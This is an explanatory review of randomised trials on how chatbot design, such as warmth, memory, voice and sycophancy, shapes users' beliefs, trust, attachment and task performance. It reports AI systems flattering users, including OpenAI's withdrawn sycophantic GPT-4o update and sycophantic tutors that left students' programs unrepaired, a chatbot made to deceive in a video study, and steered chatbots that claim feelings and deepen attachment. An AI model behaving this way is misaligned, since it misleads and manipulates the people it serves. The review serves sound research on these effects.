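# Randomised trials of how AI system design affects people's beliefs, perceptions and task performance

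## What these trials randomise and what they measure

A randomised controlled trial assigns people or tasks to conditions by chance, so that researchers can attribute a difference in outcome to the condition. In trials of AI system design, the conditions differ in some feature of the system, which is usually a chatbot built on a large language model (a program trained on a large amount of text to produce replies). One group might get a chatbot with a warmer tone, or one that remembers earlier conversations. The outcome is something measured in the people who use the system, such as an opinion, a rating or a score on a task.

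Developers need this kind of evidence when they must choose between two versions of an assistant and want to know which leaves users better informed, better able to judge the system and better at their task. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such decision that went wrong. The company tested an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, on a small number of users in an A/B test, a randomised comparison among live users. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Users seemed to like the new version, though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April because of its sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to affirm users' views or actions whether or not affirmation is warranted. The test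 had measured whether users liked the update, but it had no good measure of how the update affected their judgement.

### Choice and chance

Surveying existing users is the cheapest way to compare two assistants, but the results may reflect who chose each assistant rather than how it affected them. If users of a warm companion app are lonelier than users of a plain assistant, the app may make people lonely, or lonely people may be more likely to choose it. In *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025), a survey of how students and employees see their university's chatbot and ChatGPT, the researchers acknowledge that self-selection may have biased their comparison and that the design does not support causal conclusions. Their survey software also made every respondent rate the university's chatbot first.

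Better observational designs reduce the problem. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compared Reddit users' posts from the year before and the year after they first took part in forums about AI companions with the posts of 13,383 people who used general chatbots such as ChatGPT, as well as those of voice assistant users and people who used neither. Following the same person over time controls for stable differences between people, but not for other things that happened to someone around the time they sought out a companion.

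Usage records have limits even for those who own them. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) added a randomised trial for three reasons. The platform does not collect much of what the researchers would want to adjust for, such as gender or earlier familiarity with AI. The users who volunteer for surveys are a selected group, and the researchers could not control which configuration of the model a person used.

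Random assignment works because it doesn't depend on anything about the person. With enough people, the two groups will be alike on average in loneliness, skill, patience and every other trait, including those nobody thought to measure. Any later difference between the groups comes from the version they used or from chance, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how large a difference chance could plausibly produce.

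### Comparing designs and comparing access

The term "randomised trial of AI" covers two different kinds of experiment. In a design comparison, participants are randomly assigned to use different versions of an AI system. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of a language model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship, and had them talk to it every weekday for four weeks.

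In an access comparison, some people have an AI system and others do not. AI policy researchers call this a human uplift study. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues discussed 16 such studies with the practitioners who ran them, and 15 were randomised trials that compared people given access to a language model with a control group. *ChatBench* (2025) includes a simple version of this comparison, in which people answer test questions alone and then with a chatbot's help.

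Comparing an assistant with no assistant does not show how a different design would have performed. If access to an assistant raises scores by ten points, a blunter version might have raised them by fifteen. And if a trial finds that the blunter version beats a warmer one, both may still be worse than no assistant. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial that had no group without a chatbot, so it could only compare configurations with one another. The paper acknowledges that the trial could not separate the effect of chatbots in general on loneliness from the effect of the time of year, including holidays.

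A trial with three groups can measure both the effect of having an assistant and the effect of which assistant people have. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos with a helpful assistant, with one that turned deceptive without notice in the last round, or with none. The helpful assistant raised accuracy substantially, mainly on long videos. When the assistant turned deceptive, accuracy fell to around 20% on questions about video segments the participant had not watched. A deliberately deceptive assistant is not a realistic product, but the comparison gives an idea of how much the benefit of access depends on the assistant.

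### What a trial can vary

Trials can randomise almost any decision a developer makes. Training is the most expensive to vary. It includes post-training, which shapes a language model's behaviour after the model has learned from its main body of text. In the GPT-4o update, OpenAI changed post-training, partly by adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation, costs almost nothing to change. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used system prompts to create four personas from one model. One was instructed to put accuracy above agreement, two were instructed to be sycophantic to different degrees, and a baseline had no persona instructions.

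Kirk and colleagues instead set the chatbot's personality with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken one trait by a chosen amount. Participants have a harder time talking a model out of a steering vector than out of a prompt. The same trial also randomised whether the chatbot could draw on a participant's earlier conversations and whether participants discussed personal or political topics. Because each of these was randomised separately, the trial could estimate the effect of each. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* varied voice, comparing spoken chatbots with a typed one.

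Other design choices change what surrounds the model's answers but not the model itself. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 Americans answers from Google's AI-generated search summaries. Some participants also saw reference links, coloured highlighting that showed how certain the system was of each passage, an explanation of how AI search works, or the share of other users who had found the answer helpful. *ChatBench* varied the timing of advice, comparing people who tried a question themselves before consulting the chatbot with people who consulted it straight away.

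It is easier to identify what caused an effect when a trial changes only what surrounds the answer than when it changes the prompt. Li and Aral kept the answer text the same, so they could attribute a change in trust to the links or the highlighting. Changing a prompt tends to change several things at once. Naveed and Fain's personas differed in both tone and how readily they agreed, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell which of these affected people's ratings.

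### Beliefs, perceptions and performance

Beliefs are what people take to be true or right, and trials usually measure them with an agreement scale. Naveed and Fain asked people before and after a chat how much they agreed with three statements, including that governments should ban single-use plastics, and how confident they were. Such a scale measures whether people's views changed, but not whether they learned anything. The accuracy-first persona shifted people towards disagreeing with the statements, compared with the baseline, but the data don't show that disagreeing is correct.

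Researchers need questions with known answers to find out whether users are better informed. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, gave 24 students two faulty machine-learning programs to repair, one with a sycophantic chatbot and the other with a chatbot that corrected their mistakes. Before and after each repair, the students judged 12 statements about the program, half of them true, on a slider from −100 (certain it is false) to 100 (certain it is true). The corrective chatbot brought their confidence closer to the truth than the sycophantic one did. The number of statements they got right did not detectably differ between the two chatbots, so a quiz that only counted right answers would have missed the effect.

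Perceptions are how people see the system itself. Li and Aral measured trust by asking people to rate, on seven-point scales, how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy an answer was. Kirk and colleagues asked on 0–100 scales whether the chatbot was more like a tool or a friend, and whether AI seems conscious. These ratings were about 14 and 11 points higher, respectively, with the friendship-seeking versions than with the friendship-avoiding ones. A separate set of questions, on whether AI really is conscious, measured beliefs, and those ratings shifted by about 5 points.

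Participants risk nothing by saying they trust a chatbot, so some researchers also measure behaviour. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), participants chose how many of 100 points to give an AI agent in a game with real incentives. This measures how much people trust the system, but developers want to know whether people trust it when they should. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested this by making half of a chatbot's advice to community health workers correct and half incorrect. Workers who judge the chatbot well follow the correct advice and reject the rest. Accepting output that should have been rejected is called over-reliance.

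Performance is the accuracy, speed or quality of people's work on the task. Bo and colleagues scored the repaired programs on data that the students had not seen. Naveed and Fain had a language model grade emails from 0 to 5. Later performance without the assistant needs a separate test, because a student may solve more problems with a tutor but no more than before once it is removed.

A version that does well on one of these outcomes may do badly on another. In Li and Aral, reference links raised trust in an answer just as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid. Naveed and Fain found that participants gave the accuracy-first persona 3.73 out of 5 for trust, against 4.26 for the baseline. But in a separate test of the model's own accuracy, where a scripted user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first persona ended with 81.9% of its answers correct and the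 baseline with 59.6%. The emails that participants wrote with the personas' feedback did not differ detectably in quality.

Bo and colleagues measured both task performance and perceptions in the same people. Students achieved an average of 49% of the possible improvement to the program with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, but their ratings of the two chatbots' helpfulness and reliability did not differ significantly. With a sample of 24, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in ratings. The students also thought they had improved the program more with the corrective chatbot, so they were at least partly aware of the difference in their performance.

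### An invented trial

In this made-up example, a developer randomly assigns 400 people to chatbot A, a new and warmer version, and 400 to chatbot B, the current one. Everyone discusses the same policy with their chatbot, then rates their agreement with the policy from 0 to 100. The mean rating is 54 with A and 50 with B. The standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread around the mean, is 20 in both groups.

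Each group is an arm of the trial. Chatbot B is the comparator, the condition the developer judges A against. Because the result only compares A with B, the 4-point difference could mean that A talked people into the policy, or that A had no effect and B talked them out of it. Telling these apart would require a third arm with a neutral chatbot or no chatbot.

The effect size, d, is the difference between the means divided by the standard deviation, here 4/20 = 0.2. Readers can use it to compare results from different scales. A d of 0.2 is small. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen user of A gives a higher rating than a randomly chosen user of the other chatbot about 56% of the time.

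A different sample of 800 people would have produced a slightly different estimate. The standard error of the difference is 20 × √(1/400 + 1/400), or about 1.4 points, so the 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from about 1.2 to 6.8 points. If the study were repeated many times, 95% of intervals computed this way would contain the true effect. The interval excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the data fit an effect of 1.5 points about as well as one of 6.5.

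Statistical power is the probability that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. This 800-person trial has about 81% power to detect a true difference of 4 points at the conventional 5% significance threshold. With 100 people in each arm, the power would be about 29%, so most such trials would miss a real effect of that size. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends a 0.5% threshold when a causal claim is new, which would reduce the 800-person trial's power to about 50%.

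These calculations are valid only if the developer chose the outcome in advance. A developer who measures twenty unrelated outcomes can expect one to pass the 5% threshold by chance, even if the chatbots are identical. Pre-registration, a public, dated record of hypotheses and analyses made before data collection, lets readers check whether the reported outcome was the planned one.

The developer must also show that A and B differed in warmth and in no other important way, because if A also wrote longer answers, length might explain the 4 points. A test of this is called a manipulation check, and Bo and colleagues ran one before their trial. When a question contained a mistake, a language model judge rated the sycophantic chatbot as more validating 90% of the time. On open questions, where the chatbots were supposed to behave alike, the judge split 55% to 43%, which is compatible with chance.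 But a human expert who rated a small subset of the open questions picked the sycophantic chatbot 63% of the time and the other 3%, so the two versions were probably less alike than intended.

Events after the start of a trial can also undermine random assignment. Attrition, the loss of participants before the end, is a problem when it differs between arms. If people who dislike the current chatbot quit, for example, those who remain in its arm are no longer comparable with participants in the other arms. Li and Aral lost only 2.62% of their participants after assignment, with no significant difference between groups. Contamination occurs when participants in one arm use a system meant only for another. A related problem is that participants continue to use commercial chatbots at home. *Tailored to you* (2026), a long-running experiment on personalised chatbots, asked participants how often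 they used AI elsewhere and repeated its analyses with the answers included. The results for all its pre-registered outcomes held up, although this check relies on self-reported use.

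## Varying how much a chatbot seeks a relationship

Developers decide how much a chatbot behaves like a friend. Kirk and colleagues, most of whom work at the University of Oxford or the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured how this choice affects people over a month. They varied a trait they call relationship-seeking. A highly relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have lived experiences, gradually tells the user more about itself and signals that it is invested in the user.

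Kirk and colleagues tested five versions of the chatbot rather than two, so they could estimate how the effect changes with the amount of relationship-seeking, not only whether one version does better than another. Pharmacologists call this a dose-response design because they use it to measure how patients respond to different doses of a drug.

### Training the steering vector

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer turns every word or word fragment into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list to the next layer. The steering vector is another list of the same length, which the researchers add to the activations at one layer. The hard part is finding a vector that makes replies more relationship-seeking and changes little else.

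Kirk and colleagues learned theirs from pairs of replies. Three language models wrote 5,510 test cases, pairing each user message with one reply that sought a relationship and one that avoided it. Another model graded the cases for quality, and the researchers kept the 89% that scored at least 7 out of 10. They turned these cases into 15,896 training examples and 245 test examples by cutting longer conversations at each reply.

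The training method is called Bidirectional Preference Optimization. Let G(reply) be the amount by which adding the vector raises the log-probability that the model produces a given reply. Training searches for the vector that minimises the average, over all pairs, of

−log σ(0.1 × [G(seeking reply) − G(avoiding reply)])

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. This quantity shrinks as the vector favours the seeking reply over the avoiding one. At random, about half the time, the algorithm subtracts the vector instead of adding it and reverses the goal, so that the avoiding reply should become more likely. The result is a single vector that works in both directions.

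The researchers trained candidate vectors at nine layers of Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta (one that anyone can download and modify), and at seven layers of a smaller Llama. They chose the vector that best combined control over the trait with coherent text, which came from layer 31 of the larger model. For the trial, they multiplied this vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 before adding it, so participants assigned 0 talked to ordinary Llama.

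### Why the researchers did not use a prompt

A system prompt would have been much easier to write, but Kirk and colleagues expected it to give them coarser control and to fail when participants asked the chatbot to behave differently. They tested both concerns with automated graders.

The researchers compared the steered Llama with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they prompted to show the same number of levels of relationship-seeking. Each unit of steering raised Llama's score by 2.39 points on a ten-point scale, while the equivalent step in the prompt raised Claude's by 1.83 and GPT-4o's by 0.78. Steering lowered coherence by about 0.2 points. Some of the difference in scores may come from the models themselves, since steering and prompting were tested on different models.

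The test of resistance is more convincing. Partway through a conversation, simulated users asked the chatbot to act more like a close friend or more like a tool. The steered model's scores changed by less than 0.25 points, but the prompted models' scores fell by 3.9 to 4.5 points when users asked them to be less relationship-seeking. Unsteered Llama's score shifted by 4.2 points in the requested direction, so the steered version's resistance comes from the vector. If trial participants could undo a prompt this way, many would end up using a different version from the one they were assigned.

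The researchers ran this test at strengths of −1.5 and 1.5, which are outside the range they used in the trial, so it does not show how well the milder versions hold out. Because unsteered Llama has no protection, the main analysis leaves it out and compares the two positive strengths combined (the warm versions, from here on) with the two negative strengths combined (the cold versions).

### Checking what the vector changes

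Automated ratings may not match people's perceptions, so the researchers ran a calibration study with 297 people. Each participant read three prepared conversations at different vector strengths and then chatted with a version chosen at random. They rated each version on six scales for the intended trait, such as cold to warm and tool to friend, and on three for side effects, such as incoherent to coherent. They also ranked sets of replies. Between strengths of −1 and 1, trait ratings rose linearly with vector strength, and coherence ratings showed no significant trend. The researchers used these results to set the range of strengths for the trial.

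The researchers also ran the model on 12 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Across the range of settings used in the trial, general knowledge scores stayed between 80.2% and 82.0%, and school mathematics scores between 89.4% and 94.2%. The warm and cold versions that participants talked to were therefore about equally capable.

Sycophancy was the exception, as its mean score rose steadily with steering, from 36.9% at −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. The gap must be smaller across the trial's narrower range, but the warm versions were still more inclined to agree with people than the cold ones. If participants grew more attached to a warm chatbot, they may have been responding to its friendliness or to its agreement, and the trial cannot separate the two. Other trials have varied sycophancy more directly. The intended trait also combines several behaviours, so a developer who wants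 to keep the humour but remove claims of lived experience cannot learn from this trial how much each contributes.

### A month of conversations and a single session

The main trial ran between April and June 2025. Its 2,028 participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research, and matched the UK census on age, gender and race. A randomly chosen half talked about their own emotional and personal concerns and the other half about UK policy, choosing each day from 25 subjects. Half of the participants had a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier conversations and was instructed to use them, and the other half had one that started afresh each time.

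Five strengths, two topics and two memory conditions made 20 combinations, with about 100 people in each. The design is efficient because every participant contributes to the comparisons of strength, topic and memory. The comparison of warm with cold versions uses four-fifths of the sample.

Each conversation lasted 5 to 10 minutes. Participants rated the chatbot after each one, answered questions about attachment every Friday and completed a longer survey at the end of the four weeks. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 1,820 (91.2%) reached the final session, and the researchers found no evidence that dropout differed between arms.

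In a separate study, researchers gave 1,506 people from the same pool one session of 30 to 40 minutes, then surveyed them again about a month later, with no conversations in between. They also randomised strength, topic and memory within this study, but they did not randomise who joined which study. People who sign up for a month of daily conversations may be keener on chatbots than people who sign up for a single session, so a difference between the two studies' results may reflect who took part.

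The timing of the surveys also differed. People in the month-long trial answered the final survey straight after their last conversation, while those in the single-session study answered the matching survey weeks after theirs. A belief that appears only in the month-long trial might need many conversations to form, or it might form quickly and fade. Distinguishing these explanations would require a trial that randomised the number of sessions and surveyed everyone at the same interval after their last one.

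### Liking falls and attachment rises

After the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 0–100 scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, a change unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). About half of the change came from lower ratings of the warm versions and half from higher ratings of the cold ones. Over the month, participants rated the warm versions an average of 5.44 points more engaging (95% confidence interval 3.42 to 7.46) and 7.40 points more likeable (5.35 to 9.45), but not clearly more helpful (0.22, from −1.85 to 2.29).

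This is the trial's most useful result for developers, because they often train models on ratings of single conversations. A company that compared the versions after one conversation would have overestimated the later advantage nearly threefold. The trial followed the same randomly assigned people across sessions, so this comparison does not depend on the single-session study.

Attachment, by contrast, increased. The main measure, which the researchers call separation distress, was how strongly participants agreed each Friday with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement was 6.04 points higher with the warm versions (p < 0.001). It rose in every arm, by 1.92 points a week on average, and slightly faster with warmer versions. Participants also rated the warm versions 10.34 points higher for making them feel understood, although this rating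 fell in all arms over the month.

The conversation topic affected some outcomes more than the chatbot's personality did. The reliance measure combined two statements, one about acting on the chatbot's advice or information and one about wishing to discuss problems with it between sessions. Reliance was 8.61 points higher (6.35 to 10.87) among people who discussed emotional topics than among those who discussed policy, while the warm and cold versions differed by 2.71 points. The two topic groups differed in more than subject matter, because the researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for one side in the policy conversations, which made it more like a debater than a confidant.

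Giving the chatbot memory had little effect. It did not change how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot, although 83.6% of those whose chatbot had memory thought it was personalised, compared with 33.0% of the rest. People did see a chatbot with memory as slightly more of a friend (2.98 points, from 0.47 to 5.50). One possible reason for the weak results is that warm versions seemed to have memory even when they didn't. Participants rated them 8.93 points higher on seeming to remember earlier conversations. The trial also tested only one kind of memory, in which a second model summarises short daily chats. A system with years of a person's messages might have a different effect.

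### Beliefs about AI and effects on wellbeing

The shift from seeing the chatbot as a tool towards seeing it as a friend (14.48 points, interval 11.67 to 17.28) was one of the largest effects in the trial and was present by the end of the first week. On average, people still saw the chatbot more as a tool than a friend.

Beliefs about AI in general shifted less. Belief that AI really is conscious differed by 4.93 points (p < 0.001) on a combined measure of five questions, including whether AI can feel pain and pleasure, but most participants still doubted it. The single-session study found no such difference a month later (0.63 points, p = 0.569). Both estimates come from randomised comparisons, so contrasting them gives stronger evidence than comparing average levels would. However, the studies measured belief at different times. Participants in the single-session study had not talked to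 the chatbot for weeks, while those in the other study had just been talking to one that claimed feelings.

None of this came with a measurable change in wellbeing. The researchers combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing into one score for emotional health and one for social health. The difference in emotional health between warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05) in the revised paper and −0.02 (−0.10 to 0.06) in an earlier version. These intervals are narrow enough to exclude anything but a very small average effect over four weeks. Warm versions improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by 2.89 points (1.67 to 4.12), but this effect shrank over the month.

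The wellbeing result provides little evidence about whether using a chatbot is good for people, since both groups used one every weekday. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, addressed that question by randomly assigning 625 active ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Those who stopped for 14 days became less lonely relative to those who stopped for one (by about 0.10 standard deviations, if the coefficient is standardised, p = 0.03) and spent more time with other people, although most of them used AI mainly for practical tasks. Chatbots could displace some human company without a warm chatbot displacing more of it than a cold one.

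Kirk and colleagues can address the question of access only by comparing their month-long study with their single-session study. People who discussed policy for a month ended with better emotional health than people who had one session, but people who discussed emotional topics for a month did not. The researchers suggest that the time spent on emotional conversations would have done more good elsewhere. This is a hypothesis at best, because they did not randomise people between the two studies.

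### More warmth is not always more appealing

Most outcomes followed a curve as the chatbot's relationship-seeking increased. Engagement, likeability, attachment, seeing the chatbot as a friend and wanting AI companionship in future all rose from the cold end of the scale, peaked at a strength of 0.5 and fell at 1. Belief that AI is conscious instead rose in a straight line.

A two-arm trial could have missed this. A researcher who compared ordinary Llama with the 0.5 version would have concluded that warmth makes a chatbot more appealing, and one who compared 0.5 with 1 would have concluded the opposite. The pooled comparison between warm and cold versions also averages the most appealing dose with one that people liked less, so it may understate the effect for a developer choosing a moderate level of warmth.

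With only five doses, the location of the peak is approximate. Appeal was higher at 0.5 than at 0 or 1, but the true maximum could be somewhat to either side of 0.5. It is also unclear why appeal falls at the highest dose. Incoherent replies are an unlikely cause, given the calibration study. Kirk and colleagues compare the drop to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human, and suggest that users recoil when a machine claims too much emotion or experience. Another possibility is that Llama expresses intense warmth clumsily and a better model would not put people off.

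To see where commercial systems fall on the curve, the researchers had GPT-4.1 score replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Relationship-seeking increased by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale (0.69 to 1.20). The median 2025 model matched a steering strength of 0.27 (0.21 to 0.39), which is close to the most engaging strength. But the match is based on single replies to 100 test prompts, and two models with the same score may behave differently over a month.

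### Is it dependency?

Kirk and colleagues interpret their results with an idea from addiction research: "liking" something and "wanting" it can change separately, so a person may go on seeking an experience that they enjoy less and less. The researchers measured liking by ratings of likeability and engagement, and wanting by separation distress, then sorted participants by whether each rose or fell over the month. In the earlier version of the paper, 44.8% of people rose on both, 19.1% fell on both, 12.7% liked the chatbot more without wanting it more, and 23.4% wanted it more while liking it less. The researchers describe this last pattern as a signal of dependency.

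If both trends were random noise, about a quarter of people would land in each group, so the 23.4% is not alarming in itself. The evidence is the difference between arms, which the researchers express as a number needed to harm, the number of people who must be exposed for one additional person to show the pattern. For warm versions compared with cold ones, it is 23 in the revised paper and 20 in the earlier one, which means the share of people showing the pattern was 4 to 5 percentage points higher with warm versions. The odds ratio in the earlier paper implies that about 21% of people with a cold version showed the pattern and about 26% of people with a warm one.

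The researchers used a one-sided test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction and so makes it easier to reach significance. In a two-sided test, the p-values would roughly double. The earlier paper's result for warm and cold versions (p = 0.012) would still be significant, but the corresponding result for emotional topics (p = 0.037) would not. The size of the gap between each person's two trends also differed between arms, by 0.44 to 0.65 standard deviations. This supports the researchers' interpretation because it means the result does not depend entirely on how they drew the boundaries between groups.

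It is harder to accept that these results show dependence. Separation distress was measured with one question, asked four times, and most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. People can be sad that a pleasant routine is ending without being dependent on it, and 93.2% of participants agreed that they had enjoyed the study. This would not explain why agreement with the distress question was higher in the warm arms, but the difference may reflect sadness rather than dependence. Liking also had further to fall among people who began with a high opinion of a warm chatbot.

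The researchers added a behavioural measure to guard against such problems. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and invited them to say goodbye to the chatbot, for no extra pay. About 44% did so, and they reported much more separation distress than those who left without a goodbye (65.6 against 35.9 on the 0–100 scale), which suggests that the survey question measures something real. But goodbyes were not significantly more common with warm versions than with cold ones (p = 0.389). They were most common at the moderately warm dose and fairly common at the coldest, perhaps because people were curious how such a formal chatbot would respond. The only measure that required unpaid effort therefore supports the dose-response curve better than it supports the simple claim that warmth creates attachment.

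Another review also gives reason for caution about clinical terms. In *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, Dolan (2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. The reviewers concluded that people can form meaningful connections with these systems, but that the studies do not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Severe addiction involves continued use despite harm, and Kirk and colleagues found no average harm from warm versions. They acknowledge this difference and call for research on clinical markers of dependence.

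The evidence is also weaker than some summaries suggest. In the trial, warm versions increased people's stated intention to seek AI companionship in future by 5.83 points (3.20 to 8.46). In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk that presented the trial, the speaker went further and said that relationships with AI systems lead to self-reinforcing loops of attachment and separation distress. The evidence for such a loop is a correlation, in which people who were sadder to finish their conversations were also more likely to want companionship later. Some people may simply be inclined to both.

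The researchers paid participants to come back each weekday, so they could not observe whether people with a cold chatbot would have stopped using it or whether people with a warm one would have used it for hours. Both matter to a developer. Kirk and colleagues think harm is most likely with heavy use because it crowds out healthier activities, which ten minutes a day is unlikely to do.

The sample size is another limitation. The researchers ran 104 tests for groups who were especially sensitive to the combination of a warm chatbot and emotional topics, and found none after correcting for the number of tests. That is mildly reassuring, but a trial with about 100 people in each combination of conditions would detect only large differences between groups. A severe reaction that affects one user in 10,000 would probably not occur among 2,028 people, but it could still affect thousands of users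 of a popular chatbot.

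## Voice, text and topic in a four-week trial of ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned how participants communicated with the chatbot and what they talked about. Unlike Kirk and colleagues, they let participants talk for as long as they liked each day, and this lack of control over usage is the main difficulty in interpreting the results.

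### Nine conditions

The researchers gave participants new ChatGPT accounts running GPT-4o, each set up for one of three modalities. The text group could only type. The other two groups had Advanced Voice Mode, in which a single model takes in speech and replies in speech. One voice group had an engaging chatbot, whose system prompt described it as "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and included instructions to express feelings and reflect the user's. The other had a neutral chatbot, instructed to stay formal whatever the user's mood.

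The researchers also assigned each participant one of three types of daily conversation. Some people received personal prompts, such as reflecting on a treasured memory, some received practical ones, such as learning to budget, and the rest chose their own subjects. Combined with the three modalities, this made nine conditions, with an average of 109 people in each by the end.

Comparing the two voices isolates the chatbot's personality, because both groups spoke to the same system with different instructions. The comparison between voice and text is harder to interpret, because both voice prompts moved the chatbot away from its default personality and the text condition had no matching prompt. If engaging voice and text produce different results, the cause could be the sound of a voice or the instruction to be captivating. A typed version of the engaging chatbot would have separated the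 two. People in the voice conditions could also type, because the researchers could not switch typing off on the platform, which would tend to shrink any difference between voice and text.

### Who finished the trial

The researchers analysed 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, or 39%. To complete the study, participants had to fill in every weekly survey, miss no more than three daily surveys in a row and have at least ten conversations in their assigned modality.

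Neither paper on the trial gives how many people left each condition. The smallest condition had 99 people at the end, so the groups finished at similar sizes, but different kinds of people could have dropped out of each. The ten-conversation rule is a particular concern because nearly 70% of those who finished had never used ChatGPT's voice mode. Someone in a voice condition who disliked talking aloud could type instead and then fail the rule, whereas people in the text condition had no voice mode to switch to. The voice groups may therefore contain more people who enjoy speaking to a chatbot.

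### What the researchers measured

The trial used questionnaires to measure four outcomes: loneliness (scored from 1 to 4), socialisation, meaning contact with family and friends (0 to 5), emotional dependence (1 to 5) and problematic use (1 to 5). The dependence scale covers feelings such as an intense longing for a partner. Problematic use means signs of addiction to ChatGPT, such as preoccupation, withdrawal symptoms and loss of control.

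The researchers measured loneliness and socialisation before the trial began, but first measured dependence and problematic use after participants had spent a week with their assigned chatbot. If the engaging voice made people dependent within days, those first scores would already include that effect, and an analysis that adjusted for them would miss it.

### Results for voice and topic

On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the month but also socialised less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT caused either change. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a later trial, makes the same point.

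The comparisons between conditions do not have this problem. In the March 2025 version of the paper, people who used either voice reported less loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use than people who typed. Those who had personal conversations reported more loneliness than those who chose their own subjects, but less dependence and problematic use. The effects were small. For example, the estimated effect of the engaging voice on dependence was −0.114 compared with text, or about a tenth of a point if the estimate is in the units of the five-point scale.

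However, all of these estimates come from regressions that adjust for how long people used the chatbot, so they compare voice and text among people who spent the same amount of time on it.

### Why adjusting for time can mislead

Researchers often adjust for characteristics such as age, which the assigned condition cannot change. But the version of a chatbot that people receive may affect how long they spend with it. People given the engaging voice spent longer on average than people who typed, at least by the researchers' measure.

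In a hypothetical example, a developer assigns 100 people to use a chatbot by text and 100 to use it by voice. Half of each group has a lonely month for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. Lonely people use the chatbot more, and voice adds five minutes a day to each person's use. Neither version affects loneliness.

| People in each group | Minutes a day with text | Minutes a day with voice | Loneliness at the end |
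|---|---|---|---|
| 50 lonely people | 10 | 15 | 3 |
| 50 other people | 5 | 10 | 2 |

Average loneliness is 2.5 in both groups, so a simple comparison correctly shows no effect. But among people who used the chatbot for 10 minutes a day, those in the text group are the lonely people, who score 3, and those in the voice group are the others, who score 2. Comparing only these people makes voice appear to reduce loneliness by a full point, because matching people on time undoes the balance that random assignment created. A linear regression that adjusts for minutes gives the same wrong answer.

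Fang and colleagues also adjusted for people's starting scores. This would solve the problem if the lonely people in the example had been lonely from the start, but not if something during the trial, such as a breakup, had made them lonely.

Adjusting for time can also give a developer the wrong number even when there are no such hidden differences. Suppose each extra minute of use a day raises dependence by 0.02 points, and voice adds five minutes a day but lowers dependence by 0.1 points in some other way. The two effects cancel out, so voice leaves dependence unchanged, but the adjusted estimate is still −0.1. That estimate is correct for a fixed amount of use, but a developer deciding whether to launch a voice feature needs the overall effect, including the effect of any extra use the feature causes.

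The papers do not report unadjusted estimates, although the companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, plots the average change in each condition. The unadjusted difference can be roughly calculated by multiplying the coefficient on time by the gap in time between the groups and adding the result to the adjusted difference. With the average times that Fang and colleagues report, and a standard deviation of about 2.7 minutes that their figures imply, the estimate for engaging voice on dependence shrinks from −0.114 with the adjustment to about −0.04 without it. About two-thirds of the apparent benefit therefore depends on the adjustment. The calculation gives no confidence interval, so it cannot show whether the −0.04 differs from zero.

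The way time was measured may add another bias. Typed chats have no recording to time, so the researchers estimated duration from the gaps between messages. They counted a gap in full if it was under a minute and as 15 seconds if it was longer, so someone who spent three minutes writing a message was credited with only 15 seconds. If this method misses more of the time people spend typing than talking, as the researchers think it may, a text user has probably spent longer with the chatbot than a voice user with the same recorded time. Since heavier use went with worse outcomes, this would make voice look better than it is.

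Other analyses also weaken the case for voice. Fang and colleagues fitted a mixed model, which allows for repeated measurements of the same person, and found no significant effect of voice or conversation type. The degrees of freedom in another of their analyses match 4,905 rows of data, or five for each participant. If that analysis treated the five rows as separate people, its standard errors could be too small by a factor of up to √5 (about 2.2), and some of its significant results may be due to chance.

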